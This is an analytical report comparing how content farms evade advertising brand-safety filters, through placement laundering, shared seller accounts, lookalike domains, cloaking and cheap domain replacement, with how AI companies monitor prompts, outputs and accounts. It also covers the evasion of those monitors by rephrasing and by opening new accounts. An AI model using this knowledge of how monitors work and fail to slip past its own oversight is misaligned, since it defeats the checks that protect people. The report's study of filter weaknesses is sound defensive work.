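# What evasion of advertising brand-safety filters shows about monitoring AI outputs

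## What do advertising filters and AI output monitors each do?

In advertising, brand safety means keeping ads away from content that no mainstream advertiser wants to fund, such as terrorist propaganda or pirated films. The problem grew with programmatic advertising, in which software buys ad space, usually by auction as a page loads. Because the buyer never sees the page, advertisers pay verification vendors such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to classify pages and check where ads ran. There are far too many ads for people to do this by hand. DoubleVerify alone measured 9.5 trillion ad transactions in 2025, or about 300,000 a second, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

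Companies that run AI models do a similar job with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They use them to check what users ask and what the models answer, so that a chatbot does not, for example, explain how to make a weapon. In both fields, some people want the filter to fail. A content farm, a site or network that mass-produces cheap pages to earn advertising money, loses income on every page the filters reject. A user who wants forbidden help gets little from an answer that a classifier cuts off. This report compares the two fields because advertising has the longer public record of people trying to evade filters and companies trying to stop them.

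### One ad, from advertiser to page

A shoe company, for example, decides what it won't advertise beside, and its agency turns that policy into settings on a buying platform (also called a "demand-side platform"), such as Google's Display & Video 360. A publisher, the owner of a website, offers its ad space through a selling platform. An exchange connects the two platforms. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a law firm's summary of an American antitrust ruling, describes the exchange as a marketplace that collects and ranks bids from many buying tools almost instantly.

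When somebody opens a page, code on the page calls the selling platform. The exchange then sends out a bid request, a short message with the page's address and some facts about the reader's device. The shoe company's buying platform has a few milliseconds to decide whether to bid.

That is too little time to read the page, so the vendor reads it beforehand. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, describe the routine: vendors collect a page's text and title, run language-processing models and hand-written rules over them, and store a risk level for each of several categories, such as violence or drugs. The pre-bid filter is then mostly a lookup. The buying platform takes the address from the bid request, finds the stored score in its own copy of the vendor's data, and declines to bid if the score breaks the shoe company's rules.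 The score may belong to a single page or to a whole domain, as the trade publication PPC Land explains. (Some publishers also call a vendor from their own page code, and there the vendor may classify the page on the spot.)

A page that the vendor's software has never visited has no score. Display & Video 360 sends each new address to IAS, which usually returns a classification within 24 hours. It is unclear whether ads can run on the page in the meantime. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification* states that the platform won't bid where it has no information, but it also lists an optional setting for blocking unrated addresses, which would be redundant if the first statement held everywhere. PPC Land reads the option as leaving the choice to the buyer. For a site that publishes hundreds of new pages a day, that setting could affect whether ads run on many pages before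 they are rated.

The lookup can also fail because the address in the bid request often stops at the domain. IAB's *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the online advertising trade body, gives the example of a basketball story whose full address names the player and the topic, while the bid request contains only "espn.com". DoubleVerify found that more than a third of auctions on article pages of the 100 largest US news publishers passed nothing beyond the domain, as Rijo reports in *Explaining post-bid verification* (2026). Verification vendors have a stake in both accounts, since executives of DoubleVerify and IAS co-chaired the group behind the guide, but buyers can check what a bid request contains.

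If the shoe company wins the auction, its ad arrives on the page inside a script from the vendor, which the company's ad server wrapped around the ad before the campaign began. In this step, called post-bid verification, the script loads first and compares the full page address, the device's network address and the position of the ad slot with the advertiser's settings. In monitoring mode, it logs the result and the ad appears regardless. In blocking mode, it suppresses the ad, but by then the purchase has in effect gone through. According to IAB, a check this late can't save the first $100 that goes to a bad site, but it can save the next $100,000 because the buyer can steer its future bids elsewhere.

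The script also does not always collect enough data to classify an ad view. The Media Rating Council (MRC), which sets standards for advertising measurement, requires accredited vendors to disclose what share of ad views returned a usable signal when checked for bots and fraud. In the MRC's worked example, 85 out of 100 views did, and the vendor must report the other 15 as unknown rather than count them as clean.

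### The floor and where it came from

Vendors need a list of what counts as bad before they can score pages, and the industry's shared list grew out of a scandal. On February 9, 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for household brands such as Mercedes-Benz and Waitrose were running on YouTube videos for hate groups and helping to fund those groups, according to Streaming Media's *YouTube Responds to Advertiser Pullout Offers Stronger Controls*. The British government suspended its YouTube advertising. Marks & Spencer and HSBC also pulled their ads, and Google's head for Europe, Matt Brittin, publicly apologised on March 20, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). Google said that users uploaded 400 hours of video every minute. Rijo writes in *Explaining brand safety* (2026) that The Times counted more than 250 advertisers that suspended spending.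 The day after the apology, Schindler (2017) promised stricter default settings, easier exclusion of sites and channels, and more human and automatic reviewers in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*.

The trade body for American advertising agencies, the 4A's (2018), then published a "Brand Safety Floor" of 13 content categories that an advertiser might choose never to fund. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, issued its own version in 2020 with eleven categories, and later added misinformation as a twelfth. The others include explicit sexual content, illegal arms, piracy, hate speech, illegal drugs and terrorism. Above the floor, GARM set three tiers of risk for material that some advertisers will accept and others won't. For instance, promotion of graphic terrorist activity falls below the floor, while a news feature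 about terrorism counts as low risk. Platforms also took up the scheme. Meta claimed that Facebook's content rules matched or exceeded the floor in every category, as Griffin notes in *From brand safety to suitability* (2023).

The floor covers harmful content but almost no content that is merely worthless. Its entry for spam lists only malware and phishing, so a site full of machine-written recipes and ads can pass all twelve entries. Vendors sell separate products against such AI slop (low-value material that people mass-produce with AI to earn money). DoubleVerify launched one for the open web in 2025, and IAS put one into open beta in April 2026.

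The common list no longer has an owner. WFA's *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022) now opens with a notice that GARM ended on August 8, 2024. The social network X had sued before then. In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the agency groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had colluded to impose a common floor. They settled, and a court finalised orders barring them from such agreements. A later FTC case against Havas brought the last of the six largest agencies under a similar order.

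A common vocabulary would not be enough to make vendors agree. Smith and colleagues compared the ratings that DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle gave to news articles. The three companies disagreed about overall safety on 41.57% of the articles they had all rated.

### One AI request

When a person types a question into a chatbot, the AI company hosting it can check the prompt before the model answers. A classifier, often smaller and cheaper to run than the answering model, uses the question and the earlier conversation to estimate how likely it is that the person wants something forbidden. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system refuses.

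If the prompt passes, the model writes its response in tokens, each a word or part of one. An output classifier can check the text as the model writes it and stop the response mid-sentence. Checking the response is useful because a person can word a dangerous request innocently, so the danger may only become visible in the reply. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a published example of checking both the prompt and the response.

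After a conversation ends, a usage classifier sorts it, or the whole account, by what the person is using the AI for. This can reveal patterns that a check on a single response would miss. One question about a pathogen is little evidence of misuse, but there is more reason for concern if an account asks forty in a month and also asks where to buy laboratory equipment without paperwork. The company may then warn the user, close the account or adjust its earlier checks. Companies differ in which of these layers they run, and none apply when someone downloads a model and runs it at home.

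The AI monitoring layers correspond only roughly to the advertising ones. A prompt check comes early, like a pre-bid filter, but it examines the actual words, while the pre-bid filter relies on a score computed earlier. A chatbot therefore has no direct counterpart to the uncrawled page. An output classifier is closest to post-bid blocking, but it can act before all of the harmful text has been sent. Account review is similar to post-bid monitoring because both detect problems afterward and are used to block the source.

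### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter's miss rate is the share of bad items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items it flags. Both rates can be low even when most of the flags are wrong.

Suppose 1,000,000 items pass through a filter and 100 of them are bad. The filter has a miss rate of 5%, so it catches 95. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, which sounds tiny, but it applies to the 999,900 acceptable items and yields about 1,000 wrong flags. The filter has raised roughly 1,095 flags, and 95 of them, under 9%, are right. In general, if p is the share of items that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

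share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When bad items are this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, f. Even if the filter caught all 100 bad items, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting f to 0.01% instead would raise that share to about 49%.

The base rate, p, matters just as much, and it may differ a great deal between advertising and AI monitoring. In one case study in the IAB guide, 11.7% of a computer manufacturer's ad views were in risky places before it turned on pre-bid filtering. If we take that figure at face value, about 99% of the same imaginary filter's flags would be right. An AI company looking for a handful of would-be poisoners among millions of ordinary users is much closer to the first case. It must choose between blocking a thousand innocent requests and paying people to read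 eleven or twelve files for each correct flag.

Trade literature may use "false positive rate" differently from the definition above. The IAB guide gives a rate of around 20% for tools that match keywords in page addresses, but from its explanation this appears to be the share of *flags* that are wrong. The guide also describes a large advertiser with 1% of its ads flagged. At those rates, a million ad views would produce 10,000 flags, 2,000 of them mistaken. Since about 990,000 of the views would be safe, the false-positive rate as defined above would be about 0.2%.

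All of this arithmetic assumes that the bad items don't change, but an adaptive adversary is someone who changes their behaviour to get past the filter. If the people behind the 95 caught items learn what the 5 missed ones had in common, next month's miss rate will be higher even though the filter hasn't changed. According to Rijo, the MRC's fraud standard warns that fraudsters learn what the filter catches when blocking is visible at the bid stage, and it makes detection after the fact mandatory while leaving up-front filtering optional. A user who is willing to rephrase and try again plausibly learns the same thing from a chatbot's refusal.

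### Who plays which part

| Part | Advertising | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Evader | A content farm or other publisher that wants ad money for pages advertisers would refuse | A user who wants help that the company forbids |
| Filter maker | A verification vendor, or the ad platform itself | Usually the AI company |
| Payer for the filter | Mostly the advertiser | The AI company |
| Victim of a miss | The advertiser, and honest publishers who lose the money | Mostly outsiders whom the misuse harms |

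The table draws an analogy that may not hold. Content farms' evasion of advertising filters has been documented and measured, and so has the performance of AI classifiers under attack. That the first predicts the second is an inference, which the evidence has to test. One reason it could fail is that a content farm must get thousands of pages past the filters week after week to make a living, whereas a person seeking one dangerous recipe may need to succeed only once. On the other hand, the AI company sees every word its model writes, while the buying platform may see only a domain name such as "espn.com".

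## How do content farms get past the filters?

A pre-bid filter usually looks up a stored score, so a content farm can get past it without changing the text on its pages. The farm can make the buyer look up a different site's score, buy a site that already has a good record, or send the vendor's software to a harmless page that readers never see. If a vendor does block a site, the operator can open another. These methods can work even if the vendor's classifier makes no errors, because they change which text it classifies, or when.

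### Reporting the wrong address

In placement laundering, an ad appears on one site while the advertiser's records show another. *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising* (Kline, Cahn and Barford, 2022) describes several cases from 2015 to 2018. All three researchers worked at comScore, an audience-measurement company with monitoring software on two million volunteers' computers, so they could compare where an ad appeared with where it was supposed to be. The practice is profitable because advertisers pay more for prestigious pages. In the paper's example, a thousand ads might cost $10 on a prestigious page and one cent on a page without prestige.

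Laundering is possible because ads usually load inside an iframe, a web page embedded in another, and often inside several nested iframes. For security, browsers stop code in an inner frame from reading an outer page that belongs to another site, so the vendor's script often can't read the page the reader is looking at. It relies instead on an address passed along by a chain of intermediaries. If one of them changes the address, the checks before and after the bid can both go wrong in the same way.

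In the simplest scheme in the paper, from May 2015, code that arrived with an ad opened several hidden frames in the reader's browser. Each frame started a new ad auction under a name from a list, such as forbes.com. The scheme produced 200,000 to 500,000 ad views a day. An attack in January 2016 targeted the measuring tools instead. It replaced the browser functions that ad scripts use to record a page's address, so the scripts recorded an address from the operators' list. This attack produced one to five million ad views a day for a month.

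The most elaborate case, which Kline and his co-authors nicknamed "bimage", ran in 2015 and 2016. It used hundreds of domains with names like trainsandplaneshobbies.com, but only about five were in use at any time, and the busiest ones changed regularly. Daily volume ranged from 200,000 to more than a million video ads.

When somebody opened an adult site where the scheme was running, a frame on the page set cookies in the browser and called one of the operators' ad servers, which requested a video ad under the address of a story about home repair. A filter that looked up that story would find nothing wrong with it. The ad then played on the adult site, and its script recorded the home-repair story as the page where it played, though the visitor had never opened that story. Kline and colleagues traced between 2% and 5% of the ads on these domains to networks that cater to adult sites. They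 don't give a location for the rest.

An output classifier takes the model's text as input, so this trick should matter much less there, though this is an inference. A usage classifier that gives weight to what users say about themselves, such as their profession, may be closer to the advertiser's position.

### Sharing a seller's account

A launderer can lie about almost everything in an ad request except the account that collects the money, so the advertising industry's main defence is to check that account. Since 2017, publishers have been able to post a file called ads.txt, which lists the accounts allowed to sell their ad space. Exchanges post a matching file, sellers.json, which names the owner of each account. A buyer who receives a bid request can check the site's file to see whether the account has permission to sell, then the exchange's file to see who owns it.

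Dark pooling gets around an exchange's vetting by letting unrelated sites sell ad space through one account. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, explain it with an imaginary sports publisher. The publisher passes the vetting and gets an account, which it shares with its own basketball site. For a cut of the income, it also shares the account with a fake sports site that the exchange would have rejected. The fake site lists the account in its own ads.txt file and passes the basic checks, because the account is real and the site has authorised it. A careful buyer might notice that the account belongs to a different company, but the same is true of many legitimate sister sites, so rejecting every mismatch would block them too.

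The arrangement needs a partner because payment goes to whoever owns the account. The partner is often an intermediary that sells ad space for many small publishers. Google, for instance, runs a programme that lets a company manage the ads of many client sites through one account, so pooling alone does not prove fraud.

Vekaria and his co-authors studied 669 sites that several independent fact-checking sources had labelled as misinformation. In February 2022 they collected ads.txt and sellers.json files from these sites, from popular websites in general and from the exchanges. They found about 79,000 pools, which are accounts that more than one site claimed to use, and 11% of them included a misinformation site. Unrelated owners shared 85% of the pools with a misinformation site, compared with 41% of the others. But the pools with misinformation sites were also far larger, with an average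 of 412 members compared with 20 for the others. A larger pool is more likely to contain almost any kind of site, so this comparison doesn't show whether misinformation publishers sought out such pools.

Anyone can write anything in an ads.txt file, so the researchers also loaded each misinformation site twice and searched the live ad traffic for account numbers. They saw 297 pools in use across 38 exchanges. At least 203 of the pools linked unrelated organisations, 15 belonged to a single owner, and the ownership of the rest was unclear.

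Then they visited every site ten more times and clicked on the ads to see who was advertising. They found 55 reputable brands, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. A brand counted as reputable if its website was among the thousand most popular in the world, which is a rough stand-in for reputation. More than half of the misinformation sites in a dark pool showed ads from such brands, compared with less than a third of the sites outside one. The paper describes this as a nearly 20% higher likelihood, but the figure is a difference in percentage points.

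This is only a correlation, and it has an obvious alternative explanation: a site that carries little advertising has fewer chances both to reveal a pooled account and to show a Nike ad. Eleven of the 55 brands answered the researchers' emails, and their replies are better evidence that something had gone wrong. Eight had neither known about the ads nor intended them, and four confirmed that they already used a brand-safety service, which in two cases was IAS. One brand reported that the misinformation site did not appear in its buying platform's logs and that IAS had not flagged it. If those logs were complete, the platform had received some other site's name, so no score for the real site could have helped.

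### Lookalike names and copied files

Some farms choose a name that resembles a trusted one. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) describes a network of more than 200 sites, most of them AI-written, which the company calls Synthetic Echo. Its addresses included espn24.co.uk, nbcsportz.com and cbsnewz.com. On nbcsportz.com, ads from large retailers ran beside articles that the site had copied from Bleacher Report and reworded.

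Software that compares addresses letter by letter would not confuse nbcsportz.com with NBC's real site. The names more likely fool people, such as a buyer skimming a report of several thousand sites or a reseller's employee who approves new accounts. DoubleVerify asserts that the names mislead both buyers and advertising companies, but it gives no example of anyone being misled. It also notes that dozens of the addresses contain "sport" or "sports", and suggests that the operators were exploiting advertisers' belief that sports pages are safer than news. That could be right, but sports stories are also popular and easy to copy, so a farm might choose them without considering brand safety.

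The network's ads.txt files look more deliberate. According to DoubleVerify's *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025), the file on nbcsportz.com included sections copied from the files of CNN and Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror. The farm earns nothing directly from a copied line, because any payment would go to the account's real owner, but the line may help the site look established to a person or program that checks the file only superficially. Vekaria and his co-authors found that misinformation sites with an ads.txt file attracted about twice as many brands, on average, as those without one, which gives a farm a reason to post a file even if its contents are copied.

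Errors in these files are so common, though, that a bad line is weak evidence of intent. In the same study, 83% of misinformation sites listed at least one account that the exchange had no record of, but so did 65% of ordinary sites of similar popularity. Copying also makes the farm easier to detect. DoubleVerify's investigators found more members of Synthetic Echo just by searching for repeated files.

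In an earlier scheme, which DoubleVerify found in late 2018, bots copied real publishers' sites, and operators sold ad space on the copies through resellers that the real publishers had authorised. Advertisers saw the real site's address and a seller on that site's ads.txt list of authorised sellers. DoubleVerify counts more than 100 such schemes since ads.txt began.

DoubleVerify sells protection against these schemes, so it has reason to make them sound common and hard to catch. PPC Land notes that shareholders have also sued the company over its statements about how well it detects bots. Outsiders could check the domain names and copied files it published, but they can't check its total of 100 schemes in the same way.

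### Buying a good history

An old domain can come with years of harmless articles, links from other sites and some remaining readers, while a new one has no record, which may make an ad buyer cautious. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe a network of more than 200 sites that their employer, DoubleVerify, named AutoBait. The sites looked like independent lifestyle blogs but all carried the same AI-generated articles and pictures. Many of the domains had hosted legitimate work until their owners let the registration lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

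Gilit Saporta, who works on fraud at DoubleVerify, told Axios that the operators can exploit the history and traffic that lapsed domains already have. The traffic alone could be reason enough to buy one. Neither account shows a filter giving an AutoBait site a better score because of its domain's history.

AutoBait is a rare case in which the operators' own instructions are public. They left their prompts in code that any visitor could read, and DoubleVerify published them. The prompts call for frightening slideshows about moles and sores, with photos that look like phone snapshots rather than AI images. They are aimed at readers and never mention advertisers, vendors or filters. The closest they come is an instruction to avoid explicit nudity. This would keep a page clear of the brand-safety floor's entry on sexual content, but the operators may have added it only because image generators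 tend to refuse requests for nudity. So an AutoBait page might pass a brand-safety check without anyone having designed it to.

Other companies buy publications that are still running. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Brown Brothers Media acquired established sites on subjects such as space travel and parenting, then filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month. Dupré and Christian describe the aim as drawing readers from Google and other platforms, so this tactic too may pass an advertising filter by accident.

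Buying an established publication could still defeat a sensible precaution. Rocky Moss, the chief executive of the ad-intelligence company DeepSee, advises buyers on Google's exchange to stick to sites that have appeared in auctions consistently for over a year, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. A publication that already sold ads would meet that test on the day it changed hands. Press attention was more effective in this case. Brown Brothers Media halted publication within two weeks of the exposé, at least for the time being, as Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

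### Showing inspectors a different page

A site can also show different content to different visitors. The best-documented case is that of the bimage operators, who did this in several ways.

Most of their domains ran a short piece of code that checked the address of the page the visitor came from. If the address didn't contain the word "monkeysee", the code sent the visitor to an error message, so someone who clicked through from a search engine would see only the error. Visitors who reached the public pages found content that matched the domain name. For example, carsluxurious.com had stories and photos of expensive cars. It also had fake ads that no one had paid for. They were copies of real brands' recent campaigns, with plain links to the brands' home pages, and seem to have been there to make the site look like a normal business.

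The video ads loaded only in a browser that had picked up the right cookies earlier in the chain. The addresses expired after a few minutes, and anyone who opened the video player's address too late received a dummy program about half the size of the real one. An investigator therefore could not replay what had happened, even with a complete list of the addresses.

Kline and colleagues describe what a person would see, but a vendor's crawler that arrived without the cookies would presumably have got the same treatment. This case gives the strongest evidence of intent of any here, because a publisher who wants readers has no ordinary reason to turn away all visitors from search engines or to run ads for free. Kline and colleagues document concealment from inspectors in general, but they don't show that the operators added any of these measures after a particular vendor caught them.

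### Replacing sites faster than the lists grow

Vendors and buying platforms also keep lists of sites to avoid, and there are many sites to track. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data, had found 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages by March 17, 2026. NewsGuard counts a site only if it gets a substantial part of its content from AI, publishes that content without much human oversight, looks like the work of human journalists, and does not clearly disclose the AI's role.

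The Decoder reports that this count had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. But doubling from about 1,500 in a year means adding only 125 a month on average. Either farms were multiplying much faster by the spring, or the detection system that NewsGuard (2026) launched in March with the AI-detection company Pangram Labs was finding more of the existing ones.

Other counts are far higher. Digiday reports that DeepSee's list of AI slop grew from 96,791 to 221,194 domains in about a year, or roughly 10,000 a month. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The counts use different definitions, and DeepSee's is not limited to news, so we can't tell from them how many farms exist.

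In early 2025, DoubleVerify checked a popular blocklist from a leading buying platform and found that it lacked more than 90% of the AI-generated sites DoubleVerify was tracking. DoubleVerify did not name the platform, and the list's makers may never have meant to include every AI-written site. DoubleVerify also benefits from the finding because it sells a product that competes with such lists. Still, if new farms appear at anything like DeepSee's rate, a list that people update by hand will fall behind.

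New operators could account for the growing totals, so the totals don't show that operators replace the sites they lose. Neither of DoubleVerify's main reports on Synthetic Echo and AutoBait documents an operator moving from a blocked domain to a replacement. The bimage scheme, with hundreds of domains and five in use, fits the idea that operators replace lost sites, although Kline and his co-authors don't say what prompted each change of domain.

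One piece of before-and-after evidence comes from Hyphbot, a laundering operation that used malware on people's computers to misdirect requests for well-known sites. In November 2017, the press reported on Hyphbot and investigators published lists of the web addresses involved. In March 2018, comScore's researchers looked for laundering in a different way, by searching for single servers that appeared to host at least twenty unrelated major publishers, which almost never happens legitimately. Hyphbot was still running, but patterns based on the published addresses matched only 1.5% of the traffic that the new method found.

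The other schemes in that traffic don't explain the gap, because Hyphbot made up about 79% of the daily requests. The published patterns may have been incomplete from the start. Still, the researchers had watched such schemes change over time and concluded that operators can easily get around lists of addresses. The operators had more trouble hiding their servers, which they had to rent. Opening a new chatbot account after a ban is similar to changing addresses, though the costs may differ.

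### What a block costs the farm

Whether replacing a site is profitable depends on how much the farm spends on it and how quickly it earns the money back. According to AutoBait's code, generating content cost four cents a slide, so even the longest articles, at 56 slides, cost less than $2.25. Each slide had room for eight ads, so a reader who viewed five slides could have seen 40. But the cost of generating content excludes the domain and, more importantly, traffic, which made-for-advertising sites often have to buy.

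*Fraud Alert! AI Slop “Dream Girls” Are an Advertiser’s Nightmare* (Saporta and Gantman, 2026) describes a network called DreamScheme, whose operators ran mobile ads offering users a customisable AI girlfriend. A click led to a page of links, then to a page of fake search results that showed real companies' ads alongside links to more AI slop. More than a dozen connected sites drew over two million visits a month.

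According to Digiday, DoubleVerify noticed the scheme when its bot detector flagged sites that had mostly received bot traffic but were now getting human visitors too. A bot filter has less to detect when visitors are human, but it is unknown whether the operators wanted human visitors for that reason.

Saporta and Moss gave different accounts of who was paying. Saporta told Digiday that the scheme affected nearly every advertiser, while Moss had seen pages full of paid search links but no brand ads. DoubleVerify estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If that means about $240,000 and refers to the same two million monthly visits, each visit brought in about one cent.

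With that figure we can estimate how long a site must survive:

visits needed to break even = money spent up front / (income per visit − price of a visit)

The example below assumes that a domain costs $12.50, a site needs 50 articles, and the farm pays 0.75 cents per visitor and receives payment for every ad shown before a block. It uses traffic of 5,000 visits a day, close to what one DreamScheme site received in March 2026. Apart from the article price, the figures are illustrative and don't come from any farm's accounts.

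| Situation | Spent up front | Profit per visit | Visits to break even | Days at 5,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site, AI articles at $2.25 | $125 | 0.25 cents | 50,000 | 10 |
| New site, human writers at $20 an article | $1,012.50 | 0.25 cents | 405,000 | 81 |
| Replacement domain, same articles | $12.50 | 0.25 cents | 5,000 | 1 |
| Replacement domain, filters cut income by 20% | $12.50 | 0.05 cents | 25,000 | 5 |
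| Replacement domain, filters cut income by 30% | $12.50 | −0.05 cents | Never | Never |

On these assumptions, a vendor that blocked every site after a month would ruin the farm with human writers, at least on its first site, but barely affect the one with AI. Replacing a blocked site is even cheaper than building the first, because AutoBait's sites all shared the same articles. An operator who lost one could move its contents to another domain and recover the cost in only a day. IAS may take about that long to rate a new address, so if buyers bid on unrated pages, the replacement could pay for itself before anyone had rated it.

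The last two rows suggest that an imperfect filter is better used to reduce a farm's income per visit than to find every site. This farm earns one cent per visit and keeps only a quarter of it, so if its income per visit falls by more than 25%, it loses money on every visitor it buys, however many domains it owns. A filter could cause that drop even if it missed some sites, as long as enough advertisers used it and the remaining bidders paid less.

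A 30% cut in income would not stop a farm that doesn't pay for its visitors. If an operator bought a lapsed domain for $100 and earned one cent from each reader who arrived through old links, it would recover the price after 10,000 visits, and the cut would only delay the profit.

The example also leaves out the trouble of getting a new site approved to sell ads. A shared seller account avoids much of that, because the exchange has already approved it. It also gives exchanges a more valuable target than a $12.50 domain, since closing the account would cut off that source of income for every site behind it at once. Kline and his co-authors point out that the people behind the 2015 scheme with the list of names limited the risk to any one account by spreading their sales over several.

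## How much do the filters miss when nobody is evading them?

Filters also miss pages that nobody has disguised, and unless we know how often, we can't say how much of a failure is due to evasion. Suppose a vendor lets through 25% of a content farm's pages. If it also lets through 20% of equally bad pages whose owners hide nothing, evasion may account for only 5 of those 25 percentage points. Similarly, an AI company would need to know how often its classifiers miss plainly worded requests before blaming a failure on users who disguise theirs. The evidence from advertising includes clear examples of filters missing undisguised pages and some limits on how accurate the vendors can be, but not an overall miss rate.

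### Offensive pages with plain titles

In 2024 the head of media at a multinational brand asked Adalytics, a research firm that also sells advertising services, to check where the brand's ads were running. The brand's agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all said its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics found some of the ads on sexually explicit pages, then looked for more pages like them. *“AI” brand safety technology*, which Adalytics published that August, describes ads from hundreds of major brands, including Microsoft and Disney, on pages about explicit sex, extreme violence and racial hatred. Most of its examples come from Fandom, a company that hosts wikis written by their users.

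These pages mostly announced what they were about. Their titles and addresses named the offending subject, and one page repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. (One title spelled a slur in ornamental letters, which can defeat a simple word list, but the others that Adalytics lists used ordinary spelling.)

Many of the ads came with code from DoubleVerify or IAS. This is weak evidence that a filter failed, because the same companies also measure whether people can see an ad and whether the visitor is a bot. For some ads, Adalytics decoded a message from the buying platform and found what looked like billing labels, such as "maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety". These labels are more specific evidence, because they suggest that the advertiser was paying for brand-safety protection on that ad.

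The best evidence is IAS's own scores. Fandom's pages sent IAS the full page address before any ad auction began, so a shortened address can't explain the results. IAS returned a risk level for each of seven categories, apparently including adult content, hate speech and violence. It rated at least seven of the offensive pages "low" or "very low" in every category. IAS did rate another sexual page as high risk for adult content, so it could recognise such material at least some of the time.

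Some of the low scores are defensible, because several of the pages were encyclopedia-style articles about sexual or medical subjects, which some advertisers would accept. A "very low" score for hate speech is much harder to defend on a page with a slur as its title.

### What the vendors said

Integral Ad Science's *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* objects that a script on a page doesn't show what the advertiser asked IAS to do. Some clients pay IAS to block ads, while others pay only for monitoring. IAS also says almost all of the code in the screenshots came from its tools for publishers, which are separate from its tools for advertisers.

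DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) makes similar points and adds that an advertiser can put a publisher on an exceptions list, which overrides the content categories. According to DoubleVerify, one of the advertisers in the report had chosen only to monitor most of its campaigns.

These are good reasons not to treat each ad as a failed block. But they don't explain the IAS scores, because those scores came from a publisher tool, and an advertiser's settings don't change the risk level IAS assigns to a page. DoubleVerify said it had accurately classified all the content it was shown. Outsiders can't check that claim, because DoubleVerify's reply doesn't list the classifications and Adalytics published scores only from IAS.

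DoubleVerify also complained that the researcher had gone looking for racist terms. Anyone who wants to measure misses has to start with bad pages, though searching for them would be a serious flaw in a study of how often ads land on racist pages, since it finds the worst cases. But Adalytics didn't choose its pages by a fixed rule and report the score of every one, which is a weakness. It used examples that were easy to obtain, and it says they can't show how common the problem is or what caused it. It also acknowledges that some advertisers may have wanted these placements.

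Fandom told Digiday that the examples included old wikis with extremely low traffic (*New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*). It also said that less than 0.08% of its content had been flagged as inappropriate, mostly by mistake. Fandom has about 50 million pages, so 0.08% would be 40,000 pages.

### Pages that nobody has rated

Low traffic matters because a vendor may not rate a page until enough ads have run there. DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) explains that the company can't feasibly measure every page, so it leaves a page unclassified until it reaches a certain level of ad traffic. Advertisers who use the company's pre-bid product can refuse to bid on unclassified pages, and DoubleVerify says most do.

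This makes it hard to interpret a vendor's accuracy figure. One advertiser asked Digiday whether "99%" meant 99% of the few sites a vendor had looked at or 99% of the billions it might have looked at. Let c be the share of ad slots on bad pages where the vendor has rated the page, and m the miss rate on those rated pages. For an advertiser who bids on unrated pages,

overall miss rate = (1 − c) + c × m

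Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor has rated the pages behind 80% of the bad slots and misses 5% of those. An advertiser who accepts unrated pages would then miss 24% of the bad slots overall. Refusing every unrated page would cut that to 4%, but the advertiser would also lose all the harmless pages that nobody has rated yet. A vendor with a very accurate classifier could therefore still let many bad pages through, even when no one is trying to fool it.

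DoubleVerify gave its explanation on February 7, 2025, in response to a second report, in which Adalytics found ads for major brands and the US government on an image-hosting site known to have hosted child sexual abuse material. Adalytics researchers came across a page containing such material by accident in an archive and reported it to the authorities. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had notified the site dozens of times between 2021 and 2023.

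Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of the measured ads on the site as "brand safe" or "brand suitable". Archived visits showed that some of these advertisers' ads had run on sexually explicit pages. Adalytics did not establish that the vendors' software had identified any abuse material. DoubleVerify replied that nothing in the report explicitly showed its clients' ads next to such material.

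This case is an imperfect test of filters without evasion, because people could upload images anonymously and keep the pages out of search results. AdExchanger's *Lawmakers demand answers from ad tech vendors allegedly monetizing CSAM* reports that some pages were deliberately cloaked and set to expire quickly, while others had obvious text and images. But a vendor could learn that the site was a risk without inspecting any page, because the child-protection centre publishes which services it has notified.

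DoubleVerify said that the site accounted for 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days, and that most of those ads ran beside neutral content. DoubleVerify measures so many ads that this tiny percentage would come to roughly 370,000 ads at its average monthly volume for 2025. The percentage is not a miss rate, which would require the number of ads that reached bad pages and the number that the filter stopped. DoubleVerify gave part of the second number, saying that it had blocked tens of thousands of ads on the site that month. It also said that it had correctly labelled some of the pages as adult content.

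On the day of the report, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to DoubleVerify, IAS, Google, Amazon and two industry standards bodies, according to Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report*. In their letter to DoubleVerify (U.S. Senate, 2025), they asked how ads that it had "verified" reached the site. They also wrote that advertisers could not check for themselves because, as the senators understood it, DoubleVerify generally withheld detailed page-level records.

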